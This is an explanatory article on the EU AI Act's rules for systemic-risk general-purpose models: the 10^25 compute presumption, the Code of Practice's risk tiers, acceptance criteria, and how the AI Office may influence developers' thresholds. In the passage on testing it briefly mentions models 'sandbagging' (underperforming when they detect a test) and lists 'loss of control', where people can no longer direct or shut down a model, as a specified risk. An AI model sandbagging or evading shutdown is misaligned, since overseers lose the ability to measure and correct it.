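# Has the EU's Code of Practice changed where AI developers set their catastrophic-risk thresholds?

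## What is a systemic-risk threshold, and how can the EU influence one set abroad?

The European Union's AI Act, a law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring or border control. One chapter concerns general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many products. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, such a model becomes an "AI system" under the Act only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The chapter puts its duties on the model's provider, roughly the company that develops the model and brings it to market.

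A few of these models are subject to stricter rules because they may pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission describes this as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. The standard example is a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The few companies that build such models are called frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

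Frontier AI developers began writing safety frameworks before the EU's duties applied. A safety framework is a company's document stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. For each danger, a company typically sets a threshold, the level of capability at which the danger becomes serious, and commits to certain safeguards before releasing a model that reaches it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, calls for the same kind of document. Developers had already set thresholds by then, so the question is whether the Code led them to change any.

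### Three lines that share a name

People use "threshold" to mean at least three things, so a claim that the EU has set or tightened "the threshold" can be true of one and false of the others.

EU legislators set the legal threshold, which determines which models the heavier duties cover. A model crosses it if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, whose total roughly measures the computing used in training). The provider must then assess whether the model is dangerous, since crossing the threshold does not establish that it is.

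A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined by the developer, that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. The Code's nearest equivalent is the "risk tier". Signatories (companies that have signed the Code) must define measurable tiers, mainly by what the model can do, and describe at a high level the safeguards each tier requires. Each signatory proposes and justifies where its tiers begin. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, provides the full wording in *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its online edition of the Act and the Code.

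The developer also decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards are in place is acceptable. Under the Code, a signatory applies its own acceptance criteria, with a safety margin to allow for weak tests or for safeguards that users get round. It may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must, as necessary, restrict the model, keep it off the market or withdraw it, then add safeguards and assess the risk again.

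A hypothetical case shows how the legal line, the capability threshold and the acceptance criteria differ. A company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. This is over the legal line of 10^25, so the company must notify the Commission and assess the model's risks. Its testers find that the model can guide a person with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology through the production of a known pathogen, which is the capability threshold in the company's framework. The company therefore adds filters that block such conversations and tightens its protection against theft of the model. It then pays outsiders to try to break the filters, and they succeed twice in a thousand hours. The company has to use its acceptance criteria, rather than the 10^25 figure or the capability threshold, to decide whether that result is good enough for a public release.

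The lines can also move separately. The Commission could raise the compute figure without changing any developer's capability thresholds. A developer could keep its biological threshold but accept weaker filters, and a riskier model would then reach the public even though the published threshold hadn't changed. Comparing published thresholds alone can therefore miss what matters most, which is whether developers are releasing riskier models.

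Only the first line is the EU's own, so any influence it has on catastrophic-risk decisions made in California has to work through the second and third.

### How the Act reaches developers outside Europe

The EU can influence foreign firms through access to its market. Article 2 of the Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, covers providers that place general-purpose models on the Union market, wherever they are established. "Placing on the market" means first making the model available there, regardless of where the company trained it. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. The European Commission also applies the rules to models that a company builds into AI systems, and to models used for internal processes that are essential to a service for third parties or that affect the rights of people in the Union.

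Without reach outside the EU, the heavier duties for systemic-risk models would bind almost nobody. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which covers these models, assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it. According to the Future of Life Institute, their examples in July 2025 were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from American companies. The usual European example is Mistral AI, a French firm. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists it as a signatory, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

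A company has no obligations under this chapter for a model it keeps out of the EU altogether, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Once a model is on the European market, however, the provider must address risks from its development as well as from its sale and use.

A company normally writes one safety framework for all its markets, so a capability threshold lowered to satisfy the EU would be lower everywhere, an example of what is called the Brussels effect. A developer could in principle adopt a stricter safeguard only for European customers, but a single framework makes this awkward. In July 2025, the month the Code was published, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Safety and Security chapter, as a minimum standard of practice, may indicate the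 norms that will shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide. This was a forecast, made before any revised frameworks were available.

### The dates

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its chapter on general-purpose models has applied only since 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* shows that legislators delayed the article on fines for these providers, and the Commission's enforcement powers over them began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

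An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended articles, which keep the 2025 and 2027 dates for those models. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies against treating the new law as a broad pause.

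The timing of a change in a company's framework limits what it can show about the Code's influence. Between August 2025 and August 2026 the duties were binding, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. The Commission also promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith during that year. A company that tightened a threshold in those months therefore did so under fairly light pressure. By December 2026, full enforcement had been in place for only four months. Changes made before 10 July 2025 cannot be responses to the final Code, though they may be responses to its drafts. Drafting began in July 2024 and went through three rounds of consultation, with industry among the more than 1,400 participants, so companies' existing frameworks could also have influenced the drafts.

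### What signing the Code does in law

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives in full the Act's duties for providers of systemic-risk models. A provider must evaluate its model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave); assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level; report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these providers; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. These duties include no capability threshold or definition of acceptable risk. The tiers and acceptance criteria come from the Code.

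The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission, it creates no obligations of its own, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. But the duties in Article 55 bind every provider of a systemic-risk model, whether or not it has signed the Code.

Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets those duties. Providers "may rely on" a code of practice for this purpose until there is a harmonised standard (a technical standard adopted at the Commission's request). The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. For signatories, the Commission intends to focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. A company that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Commission expects it to explain how its measures meet the Act, for instance through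 a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's, and warns that it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. A company that refuses to sign is therefore not entirely beyond the Code's influence, because it may still have to explain how its approach compares with the Code, measure by measure.

Under Article 55(2), only harmonised standards carry a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities must treat a developer as compliant unless they can show otherwise. The parallel passage for ordinary general-purpose models, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, has the same wording. Some papers mistakenly claim that signing the Code also gives developers this presumption. The Code's own statement of objectives, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

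Article 56 may have encouraged the error. Its earlier wording, which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces, allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act (a binding decision on how to apply a law) and give it "general validity" throughout the Union. That sounds like much more than a voluntary tool, although even then the article didn't mention a presumption of conformity. The Omnibus deleted the power. In the recital explaining the deletion, EU legislators described the codes as having limited legal effect and added that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure no longer exists. To address this, the recital says that providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

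A signatory that completes every part of the required framework could still breach the Act if it sets its tiers too high to be useful.

The EU influences a threshold set by a company in San Francisco mostly by requiring the company to write it down, defend it and hand it over. A signatory must justify its risk tiers and criteria, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office can then question a tier that looks too lenient. According to the European Commission, the office will turn first to a "technical compliance dialogue", a discussion with the provider about how it assesses and mitigates risk, and can use formal powers if discussion isn't enough. Confidentiality rules protect what providers hand over, so if a developer tightened a safeguard after one of these conversations, outsiders would probably see only the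 new version of its framework and would have to guess the reason.

### Telling a moved line from a better-documented one

Because developers still write their own frameworks, a framework can change a great deal while its thresholds stay the same. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, released a sample safety framework in August 2025, drawn mainly from the Code's Safety and Security chapter. It offers example language and placeholder sections under headings such as risk acceptance determination and estimated timelines to higher tiers. A company could copy its 2024 thresholds into a template like this and include every heading the Code requires without making any new commitments.

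Evidence that the EU has shaped the lines themselves would have to be of another kind:

- a new risk category, for example a threshold for harmful manipulation at a company that had none;
- a lower trigger, so that safeguards start at a level of ability that the previous version would have let through;
- stronger safeguards at the same trigger;
- a model that the company delayed, restricted or withheld because it judged the remaining risk unacceptable.

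The last of these would be the strongest evidence, since it costs the company revenue and takes more than editing a document. A new risk category is weaker evidence than it looks if the company sets the threshold so high that no foreseeable model will reach it.

A company that restates its old thresholds in new tables, renames them as tiers or copies them into a report for the AI Office has changed its documentation but not the thresholds themselves. Documentation still helps because it makes thresholds easier to check. The Code also requires a changelog with every update, explaining how and why the framework has changed, and a company will find it harder to drop a commitment quietly when it has to give a regulator the reason.

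When a more capable model crosses an existing threshold and the company switches on the safeguards it had promised for that level, the threshold has not changed, although the safeguards may be expensive and important. Changes in wording can also be misleading. If one version of a framework refers to "meaningful assistance" to a weapons-maker and the next to "substantial uplift", the threshold may have gone up, gone down or stayed the same, and a reader can tell only if the company also publishes the test result that counts as reaching it. Some changes will turn out to loosen a framework, for example by raising a threshold or removing a category, and these count against the EU's influence, or at least against its strength.

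Even if a developer has clearly tightened a threshold, the EU may not be the cause. Developers also revise their frameworks because their models improve, their competitors revise theirs, or other governments make demands. Attributing the change to the EU is reasonable if it matches something specific in the Code, came after the Code or its drafts, and is hard to explain by the company's existing plans.

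## What does the 10^25 compute presumption decide?

The AI Office can question a developer's capability thresholds only if the developer's model counts as one with systemic risk. For most models, that depends on whether training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A provider that passes this threshold must notify the Commission and take on the duties in Article 55. It may then continue, because the Act doesn't limit the size of the models anyone can train or sell.

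### From the definition to the duties

Under the current wording of the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model can be classified in two ways. It can match or exceed the most advanced models, which the Act calls having "high impact capabilities", or the Commission can decide that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The definition of high-impact capabilities compares models with one another and mentions no particular danger, such as help with pathogens or hacking. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how it will apply the Act, the Commission expects the required level of ability to rise as the best models improve.

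A company cannot test a model before training it, so the compute presumption in Article 51(2) takes the place of a test until the provider shows otherwise.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total in advance and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use throughout the model's life.

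The provider can attach a rebuttal arguing that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. It would usually argue that the model is not among the most advanced, citing achieved or forecast benchmark scores and details of the model's size, data and design. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when the provider hears of the decision, but it must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

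A company cannot rebut the presumption by pointing to its safeguards. Even if it showed that its filters reliably stop users from getting help with a weapon, the European Commission would still classify the model as posing systemic risk and would consider the filters later, as part of the company's risk mitigation.

The Commission can designate models below the figure, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters (the adjustable values a model learns), the quality or size of the training data, the compute used, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The European Commission also mentions capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools, so wide reach could count towards designating a model trained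 with fairly little compute. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission about a model when required, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider.

### Counting the operations

For many large language models, providers can use a simple approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

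A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 comes from the operations each token requires per parameter, about two when the model processes the token and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the parameters.

A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25, floating-point operations to train, so the presumption applies. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The smaller model would cross the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. That is within current practice, since the Commission's own worked examples include models with under two billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens.

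A provider can instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. In one example, the Commission uses Nvidia H100 chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and assumes that 50% of that speed is used. On those assumptions, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days.

What goes into the total matters as much as the formula. As a general rule, the European Commission counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and the generation of synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. But the developer may leave out:

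- synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and adversarial testing;
- failed experiments that only taught the staff something;
- the training of a "parent" model used in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs.

These rules can move a model over the 10^25 threshold. Suppose that one trillion of the 70-billion-parameter model's 15 trillion training tokens are synthetic, and that the developer had the 405-billion-parameter model generate ten trillion tokens and kept the best tenth. Generating the ten trillion takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8.1 × 10^24 operations. Added to the original 6.3 × 10^24, this makes 1.4 × 10^25, so the presumption applies. If the same synthetic data were already public, the count would be only 6.3 × 10^24, although the model would be identical.

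The Commission accepts compute estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could therefore have used slightly more than 10^25.

A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the 10^25 threshold for a new model. If the company can neither learn nor estimate the original figure, the threshold for modifying a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25. A company that exceeds the threshold for a systemic-risk model takes on the full systemic-risk duties. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently be that large. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards can take far less compute, so a company can make a model much more dangerous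 without becoming a provider.

### Why a developer might want to stay below it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had safety frameworks, and their leading models are well above the compute threshold. The presumption matters more for a company that would rather not write a framework, or not discuss one with a regulator.

Meta, for example, declined to sign the Code in July 2025, but its Llama 3.1-405B, the larger model in the calculation above, is over the 10^25 threshold whether or not Meta signs. Meta has until August 2027 to comply because the model is an older one. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some of its documentation duties, but the European Commission confirms that the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

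Some Chinese developers seem unlikely to volunteer a risk assessment, since they do not appear to have published even the summary of training data that every provider of a general-purpose model must publish. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, and none from others with recent models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei. Classifying their models at least gives the Commission grounds to demand a risk assessment.

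The presumption has already affected which questions the AI Office asks providers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, and that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

A reluctant developer can try to keep its compute below the 10^25 figure, contest the classification or stay out of the European market. Even if it stays out, a customer elsewhere may build the model into a product and sell it in the EU. The European Commission then treats the original developer as the provider, unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded use of the model in the EU. If it has excluded that use, the customer becomes the provider.

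### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI models, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations. It thinks another 22 are below that level but cannot rule out that they reach it. The newest models on its list date from mid-2025, so the total in December 2026 is almost certainly higher.

Twelve developers account for the 33 models, and only one of them, Mistral, is European. The chairs of the Safety and Security chapter expected 5 to 15 providers, and twelve is within that range, though some of the twelve may not sell these models in the EU. Several of the models are only just above 10^25, including Huawei's Pangu Ultra and a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco, both at 1.1 × 10^25. The 33 also include the video generators Sora and Veo.

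Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. Many developers don't publish the necessary details, so it often has to infer compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the average error was a factor of 2.2. Outsiders therefore often can't tell whether a model is above the 10^25 threshold, and an official list would help.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, no reliable public source confirms that the Commission has published the list or designated any model below the 10^25 threshold. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab was still making its own judgements, treating OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna and GPT 5.6 Sol as systemic-risk models because they were large and among the leading models.

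The 10^25 figure has not changed. The European Commission marks the passages that the Digital Omnibus amended, and none are in Article 51, which sets the threshold. The Commission can still change the figure without a new law. Article 51(3) requires it to amend the thresholds when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It would do so by delegated act, a measure that it adopts itself but that Parliament or the member states can block. It could also add further thresholds. Because the rules for counting compute are in non-binding guidelines, the Commission could also bring more models over the threshold by revising those guidelines, for example to include the compute used to train a distilled model's parent.

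Raising the figure to 10^26, the level California uses, would have excluded most of the known models in mid-2025. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical compute estimate, only xAI's Grok-3 and, on a speculative estimate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26.

### Is compute a good enough proxy?

Recital 111 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the Act's thresholds to be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. But the European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", though it said this when defending a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, that it uses to identify general-purpose models.

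The most familiar objection is that developers need less compute to reach a given ability as their data and methods improve, so a fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of capable models. In Epoch AI's test of its own method, for example, the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B had the benchmark scores expected of a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Its training actually used 7.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. One case proves little given the method's average error, but it shows how two models with similar scores can fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

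Distillation makes the problem worse, because the counting rules leave out the training of the parent model. A company can use 10^26 operations to train a large model, then use that model to train a small one that has much of the same ability but a far lower compute count. If the company also sells the large model in the EU, it still has to assess that one. The problem is greater when a company distils another company's model, because the company doing the distilling may then have no covered model at all.

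Article 51 counts only the compute used in training, but reasoning models also perform better when they have more compute to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI considers OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini likely to be below 10^25. It declined to estimate the training compute of reasoning models from their scores because the usual relationship between the two may not hold for them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act tacitly assumes a model's risks stay fairly stable over time, and that this assumption is brittle for agents, which use software tools to act over many steps. For example, when a customer connects a model to a laboratory's ordering system, the harm it could do may change even though its training compute stays the same.

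The presumption can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research group GovAI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. Many of these will be far less advanced than the leading models of the time, but the presumption will still cover them. Epoch AI concludes that any rule of this kind must either work for a large number of models or have its threshold raised over time.

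The main argument for keeping compute is that a provider can estimate it before training begins, which gives the AI Office months of notice. Benchmark scores and safety tests require a model that is at least partly trained. Compute also combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily from records they already have. Epoch AI has doubts about a fixed threshold but still considers compute a useful proxy, because benchmark performance tends to rise with it.

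Letting developers rebut the presumption works reasonably well for models that the threshold catches unnecessarily. When it judges a rebuttal, the European Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold and whether it is among the most advanced at the time of notification. A rebuttal for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations is therefore more likely to succeed in 2026 than it would have been in 2023. But if hundreds of models exceeded the threshold, the Commission would have to spend much of its time judging rebuttals, and raising the threshold would be simpler.

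Designation is a weaker remedy for highly capable models below the threshold. On the Commission's reading, until it adopts a delegated act with other tests, a company has to notify it only when a model's training compute passes 10^25 operations, or when the company modifies a model with high-impact capabilities heavily enough to become its provider. A developer that matches the capabilities of frontier models with 8 × 10^24 operations need not report the model. The Commission has to learn of it from public benchmarks, its own monitoring or an alert from the scientific panel, and by then the model may already be on sale.

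## What does the Safety and Security chapter say about where the lines go?

Article 55 does not specify how much risk may remain. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) contains ten commitments, divided into numbered measures, and four appendices. It describes in detail how a company must decide whether a model is safe enough, but it does not set a level of dangerous ability at which the company has to stop.

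### One model's path through the chapter

Suppose Larkfield, a fictional developer, plans to sell a new model in the EU. It has signed the Code and notified the Commission that the model is above 10^25 training operations. It must approve its safety framework within four weeks of that notification and at least two weeks before the launch.

Larkfield first lists what could go wrong (Measure 2.1). Appendix 1 gives five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples it has to consider run from major accidents to discrimination, concentration of power and "non-human welfare", and it decides which of them are systemic for its model. It has no such choice about the four specified systemic risks, which every signatory must assess:

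- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

For each risk, Larkfield writes scenarios (Measure 2.2). In one, a biology graduate with little laboratory experience uses the model to solve the practical problems that would normally stop them from making a pathogen.

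The company then tests the model. Under Appendix 3, testers must try to bring out its full ability, working at least as hard as a realistic attacker would. They must also guard against "sandbagging", where a model underperforms because it detects a test. Larkfield recruits 100 biology graduates and gives them a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. Fifteen of the 50 who use the model succeed, compared with six of the 50 who have only the internet. The model has raised the success rate from 12% to 30%, a factor of 2.5.

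Next, Larkfield estimates the probability and severity of harm (Measure 3.4). The estimate can be a number, a label such as "moderate" or a grid with entries like "unlikely" and "high impact". Larkfield compares its findings with its risk tiers, adds a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable (Measure 4.1). If so, it can proceed. If not, or if it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, it must first restrict the model or add safeguards, then repeat the assessment (Measure 4.2). This rule covers further development and use of the model as well as its sale.

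Finally, Larkfield writes a Model Report for the AI Office. In the report, it has to justify in detail why the risk is acceptable, describe the safety margin and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail (Measure 7.2). It also has to include all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office must have the report by launch day, without redactions unless national security law requires them (Measure 7.7). If the office believes Larkfield is acting in good faith, it can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it first sends an interim version with the justification.

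No measure requires Larkfield to wait for an answer, so the AI Office may not read the reasons for a release until the model is on sale.

### What Measure 4.1 fixes

A company must define its tiers in terms of what the model can do. It may add other criteria, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk, but it can't rely on those alone. A tier defined only as "an unacceptable chance of mass casualties" would not be enough, because that definition doesn't include a capability.

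The Safety and Security chapter also requires tiers to be measurable. A company can't define one with a phrase like "dangerous biological knowledge" and no test for it. But the chapter doesn't require a numerical score or name a test that all companies must use, so two companies can both have measurable tiers that can't be compared.

The chapter requires at least one tier beyond what the model has reached, so when a model reaches a company's highest tier, the company has to write another above it. This rule only adds tiers at the top and gives a company no reason to lower an existing one.

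A company must define tiers for all four specified risks. For other risks, it can use different acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Harmful manipulation is one of the four, so a company can't avoid writing a tier for it by arguing that persuasion is too hard to measure.

The safety margin has to allow for weak tests, weak safeguards and the model improving after the assessment. The company chooses the size of the margin, as long as it is "appropriate". It must also explain in writing how its tiers ensure that each risk, and the overall risk from the model, is acceptable. This means it has to justify the combined risk even if it judges each of its four main risks acceptable.

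METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the template mentioned earlier, shows what a company might write. It has no official status. METR wrote it for a hypothetical developer, released it for anyone to copy and warned that the Code doesn't prescribe the template's tiers. In the August 2025 version, a model reaches the biological and chemical tier if its guidance makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. To make this measurable, METR presumes a model is in the tier if it does about as well on biological benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had already applied safeguards as a precaution. The cyber tier is defined more directly. A model reaches it if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. For harmful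 manipulation, METR left the tier blank and listed only safeguards, which suggests that the tier is hard to write.

In November 2025, METR added a second cyber tier, at 40 hours of expert work, and noted that a company might need several tiers for one risk, for example to cover help for both novices and experts. It also said it did not believe the sample was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. Commitment 1 requires a state-of-the-art framework, so by METR's assessment, a company that copied the sample unchanged would not meet that requirement.

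Even minimal tiers improved on what many developers had. In July 2025, CSET reported that recent assessments had found that thresholds for acceptable risk were almost universally undefined. It considered the requirement that signatories define their criteria beforehand critical, because this stops them from adjusting their risk tolerance when a release is at stake.

That protection is weaker than it sounds, because a signatory can update its framework "as appropriate" and the chapter doesn't make clear whether the two-week deadline before a launch also applies to updates. Larkfield could test its model, dislike the result and raise the tier a few days before release. The chapter doesn't forbid this, but Larkfield would have to record the change and the reason in the changelog and send the AI Office the new version within five business days of its approval. These requirements make a late change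 embarrassing and perhaps risky.

### What it leaves to the company

The company decides how many tiers to have, the level of each tier, which safeguards to attach and how much risk to accept. Measure 5.1 gives examples of possible safeguards, including filtering the training data, blocking certain outputs and giving access only to vetted users at first.

The glossary has no entry for "acceptable", the most important word in the chapter. It defines acceptance criteria circularly, as the criteria signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable. The chapter also sets no upper limit on the estimated probability and severity of a risk. A company could estimate that its model adds a 1% chance per year of a serious biological attack and still call the risk acceptable, as long as it gave reasons.

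The chapter is more exact about theft. Under Commitment 6, every signatory must protect its models against insiders and against outside criminals, whom the glossary describes as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Appendix 4 lists the protections, including encryption of at least 256 bits, and a company that departs from them must achieve the same objectives in another way. The only exempt models are those less capable than a model anyone can already download. This security requirement is the closest the chapter comes to setting a line itself, and a company that fell short of it would have to improve its security regardless of its own framework. The chapter sets no comparable minimum for biological, cyber or other dangerous capabilities.

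Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that the office is enforcing against definitions it has little power over and can't easily compare. She argues that a company takes a position when it decides what "safe" means, which result is conclusive and when to stop testing, yet no one obliges it to disclose these choices as decisions. She is right about comparability, but her point about disclosure is too strong for signatories, which have to justify their acceptance criteria in the framework and the release decision in the Model Report. Measure 10.1 also requires them to keep track of key decisions, and of their reasons for relying on a particular practice, and to show these to the AI Office on request. The office can therefore find out why Larkfield chose its tiers, but it will have more trouble showing that Larkfield was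 required to choose differently.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reviews related earlier criticism that the Act's duties may create an appearance of strong safety governance while leaving it unclear which risks count as systemic. The paper adds that the Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, although weaker models can also do widespread damage through manipulation or discrimination. The list of four specified risks removes much of this uncertainty for those four. The criticism applies better to the rest of Appendix 1. For example, a company can conclude that discrimination isn't specific to its model's advanced capabilities and therefore needs no tier or other criterion.

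### Do "appropriate" and "state of the art" narrow the choice?

Two terms limit the company's freedom, at least on paper. The tiers, safety margin and safeguards must be "appropriate". The framework as a whole, the tests, and the methods of modelling and estimating risk must be "state-of-the-art".

The glossary calls a measure appropriate if it is "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A company can meet this standard with best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best available at the time. The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice.

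The definition of best practice ties the standard to an industry of 5 to 15 providers. If most of them began their biological safeguards once a model gave novices substantial help, the AI Office could ask why another company waited much longer. But if several raised their tiers together, the higher level might become accepted practice, and a tier that looked lax in 2025 could look appropriate in 2027. The state of the art is harder for companies to control because it includes work by universities, governments and independent institutes.

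Both definitions also fit methods much better than levels of risk. Researchers can show that one test of biological ability is better than another, so a test can be state of the art, but it makes less sense to describe a tolerance for mass casualties that way. Two companies could get the same result from the same excellent test and disagree about whether to release the model, without either being technically behind the other. So the two terms probably restrict how a company assesses its model more than where it sets its thresholds.

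A lawyer for the AI Office would cite the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation. Recital (i) directs signatories to read every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and describes this as particularly important because AI develops so quickly. Read this way, a tier set too high for any foreseeable model to reach is not "appropriate", even if it is measurable and based on capabilities, because it does nothing to manage the risk.

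Recital (g), on the precautionary principle, recognises the importance of precaution where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. It therefore says that companies should take trends in adoption and research into account when they *identify* risks. It doesn't say that they should set lower tiers when they are uncertain, so it helps the AI Office less than its title suggests.

The company's lawyer could cite recitals too. Recital (c) requires assessment and mitigation to be proportionate to the risk. Recital (f) encourages safeguards that leave beneficial abilities intact, such as ones that reduce biological risk without unduly limiting biomedical uses.

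The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) suggests how officials might weigh such arguments. It interprets Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for risk, by considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose of each measure. It also applies proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect. Under Measure 4.1, the same methods would give the AI Office a respectable case against an empty tier, but would help less against one that is higher than the office would like.

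The AI Office could strengthen its position by explaining what it considers an appropriate tier. Under Recital (i), signatories are to interpret the chapter in accordance with the office's guidance on the Act, so this wouldn't require a new Code. The chapter's chairs wanted regular guidance of this kind. In the statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they also proposed reviewing the chapter on a fixed schedule, such as every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases.

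Companies and officials can also develop a shared interpretation of the Code without publishing anything. According to the European Commission, the Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, is meant to make application of the Code more consistent. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the office discussed how information about real-world use could improve risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Regular meetings could gradually shape what counts as appropriate, since best practice depends on what providers accept.

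### Duties that could move a line indirectly

*How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, a guest commentary that AI Frontiers published two days after the final Code came out, predicted that the Code would probably lead frontier companies to adopt safer practices. If that prediction holds for thresholds, the reason may be the Code's duties around the tiers more than its definition of a tier.

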